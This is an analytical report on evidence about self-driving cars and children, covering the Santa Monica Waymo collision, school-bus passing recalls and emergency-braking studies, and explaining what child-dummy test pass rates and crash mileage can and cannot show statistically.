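NHTSA is investigating how the taxi approached the scene as well as how it braked. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency says it will investigate whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools, whether the system keeps to speed limits there, and what it does after a collision.

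There were many reasons to slow down. NHTSA lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and the taxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school. Children are also likely to get out of cars lined up outside a school at drop-off time. However, the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* cites the police as saying that the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard.

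If the taxi had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 mph, and the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead, it would have stopped before reaching her. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If Waymo's impact speed of 6 mph is right, the taxi's braking from 17 mph took a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15², or 225. This holds however quickly the taxi reacted and however well its tyres gripped.

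The table extends the comparison to other speeds, using an assumed delay of 0.3 s for the taxi and assumed braking of 8 m/s² for both cars. Under these assumptions, the girl was 5.4 m ahead when she came into view.

| Approach speed | Impact speed with the taxi's delay (0.3 s) | Impact speed with the model driver's delay (0.56 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
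| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A person who reacted more slowly than the taxi but approached at 13 mph would not have hit the girl, while a person driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit her at full speed. Waymo's claim that its taxi did better than a human is therefore true for some attentive drivers but not others, depending on their speed beforehand.

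The taxi may have obeyed the speed limits and still driven faster than a careful parent would have, so the limits do not settle which driver is the right comparison. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The taxi had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, and going from 15 to 17 mph takes only about 6 m at a gentle 1 m/s². Its speed of 17 mph so soon after the boundary therefore does not show that it was probably speeding moments earlier, as Newton argues.

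Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster impact would have been much worse. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an average driver would have done better. But NHTSA is asking whether the car was appropriately cautious, which is a higher standard. A company that programs thousands of cars can meet that standard more easily than millions of drivers can.

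Waymo can now study the question with the Reference Driver, a model it introduced in June, five months after the collision (Waymo, 2026). The company says its older model focuses on when a human reacts to a threat, while the new one can also represent how a competent driver anticipates and avoids risks. In its announcement, Waymo did not apply the new model to the Santa Monica collision. If the new model slowed down beside the queue, the 14 mph figure would no longer be the relevant comparison.

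Both investigations appear to be unfinished. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed the case as ongoing in mid-2026. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal on 9 November, mentions NHTSA's inquiry but gives no outcome.

### Waymo taxis and school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, with some exceptions for wide or divided roads. Waymo's taxis have repeatedly failed to stop. These incidents have not led to any reported collision, but they put moving cars where children are about to cross.

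NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo taxi came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while students were getting off. The agency thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents, since Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

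Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. A taxi would slow or stop for a bus, then drive on to get out of the way because its software determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It had installed a fix in every affected vehicle by 17 November.

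In these cases the system responded to the bus but later moved off when it should not have. A test that ends when the car first stops would have counted each case as a pass. Child-dummy tests normally end at that point, so they don't check whether the car sets off again while the child is still in the road.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around buses, although Austin's school district had reported five more incidents in November after the update. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that by late January the district had recorded 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, and the fault Waymo described cannot explain any incidents there before the August release.

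At least one later incident had a different cause, an error by a remote employee. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The system prompted a remote employee in Michigan to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Because the software had stopped correctly before the employee's answer, a test of the software alone would have missed the problem.

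Those five other vehicles support Waymo's point that human drivers also fail to stop for school buses. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year. That number does not prove Waymo's claim that its cars do better. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. Waymo says only that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, and cameras on buses in two cities will not have recorded every violation by its fleet.

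NHTSA now doubts that the fix worked. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Claims Journal reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. In January, Riggs told KQED that a fleet that learns in this way should not repeat an error. He also said that incidents that looked alike were often different, and the remote employee's mistake is a good example. NHTSA will have to establish whether the old fault remains or new ones have replaced it.

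### The North Carolina crash

In March 2023, a Tesla Model Y passing a school bus in North Carolina hit a 17-year-old who had just got off. The bus had its stop sign out and its lights flashing. The Washington Post reported that June that the car was going 45 mph and that the student suffered a broken neck and leg.

The Dawn Project says that its Austin test recreated this crash, but the driver was reportedly using Autopilot, not FSD. The Washington Post also reported that he had fixed weights to the steering wheel, which would defeat the car's check that the driver's hands are on it. The crash therefore provides little evidence of how FSD behaves near buses.

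The student was also almost an adult and much taller than any child dummy. At 45 mph, a car that starts braking after 0.3 s needs about 31 m to stop, and a stationary bus with flashing lights is usually visible from much farther away. As in Austin, the main failure was that the car did not stop for the bus, and this happened before it had to avoid the student.

### Emergency braking in ordinary traffic

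Far more children encounter cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) than encounter driverless taxis. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published the best-known American study of AEB's effect on pedestrians. She compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB, using nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars of model years 2017 to 2020.

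The technology reduced the rate of pedestrian crashes by about 27% and the rate of pedestrian crashes that caused an injury by about 30%. The effect depended heavily on the conditions.

| Conditions | Reduction in pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dark or twilight, with street lighting | 33% |
| Dark, without street lighting | No clear effect |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
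| Speed limit of 30 or 35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No clear effect |

AEB also had no clear effect when the car was turning, which is a common situation at crossings.

These results are compatible with AAA's test, in which cars of the same generation hit a child dummy in 89% of runs at 20 mph. Most pedestrians in real crashes are adults and many are in plain view, whereas AAA's dummy was small and came out from behind parked cars. A system can therefore fail almost every run of a test this hard and still prevent many injuries.

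Cicchino did not report a separate result for children, and no major study of AEB in traffic appears to have done so. Children might benefit more than average, since they are mostly out in daylight and on slower streets, where AEB worked best. But they are also harder to detect and easier for a parked car to hide, and we cannot tell from the adult figures which effect is larger.

The small number of crashes is one obstacle. Suppose that a tenth of the 1,500 crashes involved children, that half the cars had AEB, and that AEB reduced crashes with children by 27% too. About 87 of the 150 crashes would then involve cars without AEB, and 63 would involve cars with it. If AEB had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. Dividing the cases again by lighting or speed would leave far too few in each group to be useful.

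### Too few children in the crash data

Driverless taxis have far fewer crashes to study. Waymo reports that its cars had 48 fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries (92% fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out to about four crashes for Waymo and about 52 for human drivers.

The headline figure is good evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer pedestrians overall, but very weak evidence about children, whom it does not count separately. If a tenth of the 52 expected crashes involved a child, human drivers would have injured about five children. If Waymo had injured one, its true rate could be anything from a small fraction of the human rate to slightly above it, because a single event can easily be due to luck.

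Counting collisions per mile does not help much either. Cruise once estimated that one of its taxis would hit a child every 300 million miles. Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, so it had covered roughly 155 million when its taxi hit the girl in Santa Monica. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have about a 40% chance of hitting at least one child over that distance, so one collision neither confirms such a rate nor rules it out. A fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child to show with 95% confidence that it hits children less often than once in 300 million miles. That would take more than eight years at two million miles a week, and the company would change the software many times in that period.

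The few recorded cases are hard to classify. KQED reports that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, but it does not identify the first. The first may have been an incident in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, when a Waymo taxi stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out and stayed there until emergency crews lifted it. Waymo said that the boy had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to leave before the car stopped, but a police officer heard him say that the car had told him to get out. Under either account, no child-dummy test covers a passenger under the wheel, and counting this case with Santa Monica would combine two different kinds of incident in one total.

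Crash rates also depend on where and when the taxis drive. School districts in Austin and Atlanta have asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. If Waymo did so, its taxis would meet fewer children and probably hit fewer, even if they were no better at avoiding them. Comparisons with human drivers are also difficult because companies have had to report minor contacts that people often do not. The girl in Santa Monica got up and walked away, and if a person had been driving, police might never have recorded the collision.

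Near misses are more common than collisions, but deciding what counts as one takes judgement. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. Her father thought it had nearly run her over, but Waymo said it would not have hit her. A car that brakes gently for a crosswalk may well stop 13 feet away, so the distance alone does not show who was right. The taxi's records of when it detected the girl and how hard it braked could settle the question. Similar records from every encounter with a child would provide far more evidence than collisions do, but the companies hold them.

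## What a pass rate can support

Outsiders don't have the companies' records, so they have to reason from small counts: three runs at a racetrack, eight on a street in Austin, and one attempt per scene by each of 26 Chinese cars. Small counts can still rule out some claims, and simple arithmetic shows which ones.

### Bounds from a handful of runs

Let p be the chance that a car avoids the dummy in one run. If p is the same in every run and the runs are independent, the chance that the car hits the dummy in all n runs is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they keep is the 95% upper bound:

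p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the eight collisions in eight runs in Austin, the upper bound on the car's chance of avoiding the dummy is about 31%. A car with a 31% chance of avoiding the dummy on each run would hit it every time in about one of every twenty sets of eight runs. The Austin result is therefore strong evidence that the car doesn't usually stop in that scene, though it may sometimes stop. When every run is a pass, the same calculation gives a lower bound.

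| Runs | If every run fails, the chance of avoiding the dummy is at most | If every run passes, the chance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 15 | 18% | 82% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

The Dawn Project made three runs at Willow Springs and 15 in Goleta. The Goleta runs mixed several speeds and two sizes of mannequin, so 18% is a bound on the car's average chance of passing across that mix. Its chance could be higher at 15 mph and lower at 55 mph.

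It takes many more runs to show that a car is reliable. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show a success rate R with confidence C as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). For a 99% success rate and 95% confidence, this comes to 299 runs, or 473 if the car hits the dummy once. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made five runs at each speed. If a car passes all five, that shows with 95% confidence only that it avoids the dummy at least 55% of the time.

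Testers can learn more from the same runs by recording how close the vehicle came to the dummy in each one. Five stops with 3 m to spare are much better evidence of safety than five stops with 10 cm to spare, though both count as five passes.

In Dongchedi's roundabout scene, about 15 of the 26 cars (58%) avoided the child dummies. If the 26 were a random sample of similar models, the 95% interval for the pass rate among all such models would be about 39% to 74%. But Dongchedi did not choose the cars at random, and several shared a driving system. If the 26 cars used only 13 different systems, and the two cars with each system behaved alike, the interval would widen to about 32% to 80%.

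The evidence about any one of those cars is far weaker, because each was tested only once. A car that passed might avoid the dummies as rarely as 5% of the time, and a car that hit them might avoid them as often as 95% of the time.

### Why eight runs can be worth little more than one

All these bounds assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same software in the same scene are not independent, because the layout, the light and the dummy stay the same. If the software mispredicts the dummy's path once, it will probably do so again for the same reason.

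*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure on one run can make failure on the next more likely. If runs are independent, a system that fails in 10% of its runs overall passes 20 in a row about 12% of the time. If each failure instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the failures cluster, and a system with the same overall failure rate passes 20 in a row about 73% of the time. If every run repeats the result of the one before, 20 passes provide no more evidence than one.

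Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that the assumption's effect ranges from very small to too large to ignore. It also finds that a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with failures. One likely reason is that a tester who keeps repeating one easy run will also get a perfect record.

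The eight Austin runs are good evidence about that one scene. As evidence of how often the car would hit children who run into the road in other places, they are close to a single observation, which would put the upper bound on that rate at 95%.

Repeating a run is still worthwhile, because driving software does not always respond to the same scene in the same way. AAA's Honda Accord stopped for the dummy in two of five identical runs. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that simulated pedestrian tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving platform, often gave different results with identical settings. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a paper on software testing, cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in one simulator were potentially "flaky", meaning that the same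 test may give a different result when repeated, so a collision in one simulated run may not recur.

To learn how a vehicle responds to children in general, a tester should change the street, the distance, and the dummy's speed and clothes from run to run, so that each run adds new information. To learn about a single scene, the tester should repeat it exactly.

### From one scene to the road

A scene matters for safety only as much as cars encounter it. The expected number of collisions per mile is a sum over all the scenes a car meets:

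expected collisions per mile = Σ (exposure × chance of failure)

Exposure is the number of times per mile that the car meets a scene, and the chance of failure is how likely the car is to hit the child in that scene. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum to find the chance of failure in a randomly chosen driving scenario. A child-dummy test estimates the chance of failure in one scene but does not measure exposure.

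The following example, with invented numbers, compares two systems that drive on the same streets.

| Scene | Times met per 100 million miles | System A: chance of failure | System A: collisions | System B: chance of failure | System B: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs out from behind a parked vehicle | 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Child crosses in plain view | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 20,000 | 10 |
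| Total | | | 1.8 | | 10.2 |

System A fails most staged emergencies, and a video of its runs would make it look very unsafe. System B passes 90% of them but hits more than five times as many children on the road. System B's weakness would be very hard to find on a track, because it would have a more than 98% chance of passing 299 runs in a row with the dummy in plain view.

The ranking depends on the exposure figures. If children ran out from behind parked vehicles 14 times per 100 million miles instead of twice, each system would have 11.4 collisions. Above 14, System A would be more dangerous. Ranking two real systems this way requires knowing how often each kind of encounter happens. Exposure depends partly on how the system drives, because a car that slows down beside parked vehicles has fewer emergencies.

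Waymo argues that pedestrians suddenly appear from behind parked cars "regularly" at the scale of its fleet, so its crash rate would not be so low if its taxis handled these emergencies badly. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often "regularly" is. Waymo's taxis had five pedestrian crashes with injuries in 170.7 million miles. If they faced one such emergency every million miles, they hurt someone in at most 3% of them. If they faced one every 20 million miles, they faced only eight or nine, and the five crashes could mean that they hurt someone in more than half. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many of these emergencies its taxis have faced.

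Cruise used exposure to defend itself after its test vehicle hit a toddler-sized dummy with its mirror at 28 mph. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* quotes the company's spokesman as saying that the vehicle was going faster than Cruise allowed on public roads. If so, that exact scene had an exposure of zero and added nothing to the sum. But the underlying fault might also have appeared at permitted speeds. A slower run with the same layout would have tested this.

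Some faults that testers find hardly matter on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these could improve safety less than fixing one fault that often causes failures.

Staged tests are still the efficient way to study dangerous scenes that are rare in traffic. A hypothetical programme of 1,000 runs, spread evenly over 100 kinds of scene, would include ten runs with a child behind a parked car. If one in 100,000 encounters on the road were of this kind, a fleet would need about a million encounters to collect ten. Ordinary driving may reveal a fault sooner if the fault appears in common scenes. Zhao and colleagues show that neither method is always better.

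### How many miles without a collision

A developer can count collisions over a long distance instead of adding up scenes. If collisions happen at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). This falls to 5% when rm is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that its collision rate is below r, a fleet therefore has to drive about 3/r miles without a collision, which is three times the average distance between collisions at that rate.

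The Daily Beast quotes Cruise's estimate of one collision with a child every 300 million miles. Supporting that estimate would take 900 million miles of driving without such a collision, or about 1.4 billion with one.

Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 100 million more than six months earlier. At that pace, a fleet would need about four and a half years to drive 900 million miles.

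Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

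Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to study them. Waymo can therefore support a claim about pedestrian injuries in general. It had five pedestrian-injury crashes, compared with 66 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 92%. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 82% to 98%.

Developers also drive billions of miles in simulation, which helps only if the car fails as often in the simulator as it does on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a check for this and illustrate it with invented data, in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Passing requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. These data give only 83%, so the simulator fails. Collisions with children are so rare that 500 road scenarios would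 almost certainly include none, so even a simulator that greatly understated the risk could appear to match.

Combining miles driven with other evidence can also reduce the number of miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with results from design reviews and verification, using a statistical method that reduces the risk of overconfidence. The size of the reduction depends on how trustworthy the other evidence is.

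### One collision against many passes

A single collision disproves the claim that a car always stops for a child, however many earlier runs the car passed, if the run was valid. A run is valid if the system was on, nobody overrode it, the dummy was a fair substitute for a child, and the car had room to stop.

Passes cannot prove that a car is safe. A car that fails nearly 1% of the time could still pass 299 tests in a row, and the passes cover only the scenes the testers tried. The manufacturer may also have tuned the car to those scenes. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers can test every category on their list and still not know how much risk remains, because covering a category does not measure how often the car fails in it.

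But companies rarely say that their cars always stop, a claim that is easy to disprove. Tesla's lawyers wrote that FSD, when used properly, reacts to prevent a collision with a child or make it less severe. That statement is consistent with a run in which the car brakes from 25 to 10 mph before hitting the dummy. A run with no braking would contradict it, though Tesla could reply that proper use includes a driver who intervenes.

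### The missing human drivers

A failed test also doesn't show that a system drives worse than a person. That comparison requires testing human drivers in the same scene, and the Dawn Project's published runs don't include any.

The car avoided the dummy in none of its eight runs in Austin. Suppose eight attentive drivers had each driven the same scene once. If five had avoided the dummy, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. If only two had, it would arise by chance almost half the time. These figures treat the car's runs as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Even so, the test showed only that FSD failed, and an afternoon with eight drivers could have provided real evidence about whether it did worse than people.

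Each human run needs a new driver who does not know the dummy is coming, because a driver who has seen it once will expect it the next time. The drivers should also choose their own speed, since a careful person might slow down before the dummy appears. Where such runs are impractical, a model of an attentive driver, like the one Waymo uses in its simulations, is a reasonable substitute if its assumptions are public.

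A crash-rate comparison depends on which human drivers it includes. Waymo uses police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Its benchmark therefore includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Its data show that its taxis injure fewer people than the drivers now on the road. That is the right comparison for judging the taxis' effect on a city, but it does not show that they are safer than a careful driver near a school.

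An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the taxis and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. The 68% reduction is smaller than the 82% Waymo reports for injury crashes, but the two figures may well count different kinds of crash.

Waymo distinguishes between having a lower crash rate and being safe enough. Before each release, it judges whether the system is safe enough using its own acceptance criteria. People who agree on every crash figure could still disagree about how much risk to children is acceptable.

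### When the software changes

Test results describe only the software version tested, so the collisions in the Dawn Project's tests of FSD version 13 do not show how version 14 behaves. The mileage calculations also assume a constant collision rate, but Zhao and colleagues note that updates can change it.

Cruise's recall in November 2023 shows how hard it is to check an update by driving. Cruise estimated that, without the new software, a crash like the one in which its taxi dragged a pedestrian could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). To confirm from mileage alone that the update had made such crashes rarer than that, Cruise would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without one. Recreating the crash on a track or in simulation would have been much faster, but it would have tested only that one fault.

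Updates can also introduce faults, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. So after each update, developers should rerun the scenes that the old version passed as well as those it failed.

Results from an older software version can still provide some evidence about a newer one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point to statistical methods for using such results when there is good reason to believe that the change was an improvement. Waymo's published crash rates combine all its releases, with more weight on recent ones because the fleet now drives more. The rates are good evidence about Waymo's overall record but weaker evidence about its latest release.

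### What a supervising driver adds

When a driver takes over and no collision follows, the record does not show whether the car would have hit anyone. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem for automatic safety monitors, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the braking was necessary. The developer has to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on the simulation. This affects most test driving because developers almost always put trained operators behind the wheel, as Kalra and Paddock note.

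The records also need to separate kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that analysts who count failures without knowing whether the system missed a danger or reacted to nothing can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious. Suppose a system makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.008%. If only 200 of those decisions called for braking to avoid a child, and all four errors were failures to brake, the system failed in 2% of the cases where a child was in danger.

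A driver can greatly reduce the risk by catching the system's mistakes. If a system fails once in 1,000 encounters and the driver misses one failure in ten, one encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision. A better system that fails once in 10,000 encounters has the same collision rate if the driver stops watching because the system is so good.

How much a driver can help also depends on the scene. An attentive driver has plenty of time to step in when the car is not stopping for a distant school bus. When a child runs out just ahead, the driver has very little time and may spend some of it waiting to see whether the system brakes. Supervision is therefore least useful when a child crosses from behind an obstruction, the scene that child-dummy tests stage most often.

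### Common claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "It always stops for children." | No number of passes can prove it. One valid collision disproves it. | A video of successful stops |
| "It stops at least 99% of the time in this scene." | 299 independent passes in a row, or more if any run fails | Five passes on a track |
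| "It usually fails in this scene." | Repeated valid failures, such as eight in eight runs, with speeds and distances | One collision |
| "Most new cars stop for children." | A representative sample of models in several scenes with children | One attempt each by cars that the testers chose |
| "It is dangerous to children on the road." | Failure rates in many scenes, weighted by exposure, or a high rate of real collisions | Failures in one staged emergency |
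| "It does worse than a human driver." | People, or a published model of a driver, in the same scene and free to choose their speed | A collision with no human comparison |
| "It injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers do." | Injury crashes per mile, compared with people driving in the same areas | A pass rate at crosswalks |
| "It hits a child less than once in 300 million miles." | About 900 million miles without hitting one, or more if it does | A developer's unpublished model |
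| "The update fixed it." | Passes in the scene that failed, varied versions of it, and the scenes that the old version passed | A few weeks without an incident |
| "It is safe without a driver." | Driverless miles or reconstructed interventions, judged against a stated level of acceptable risk | Collision-free miles with a driver supervising |
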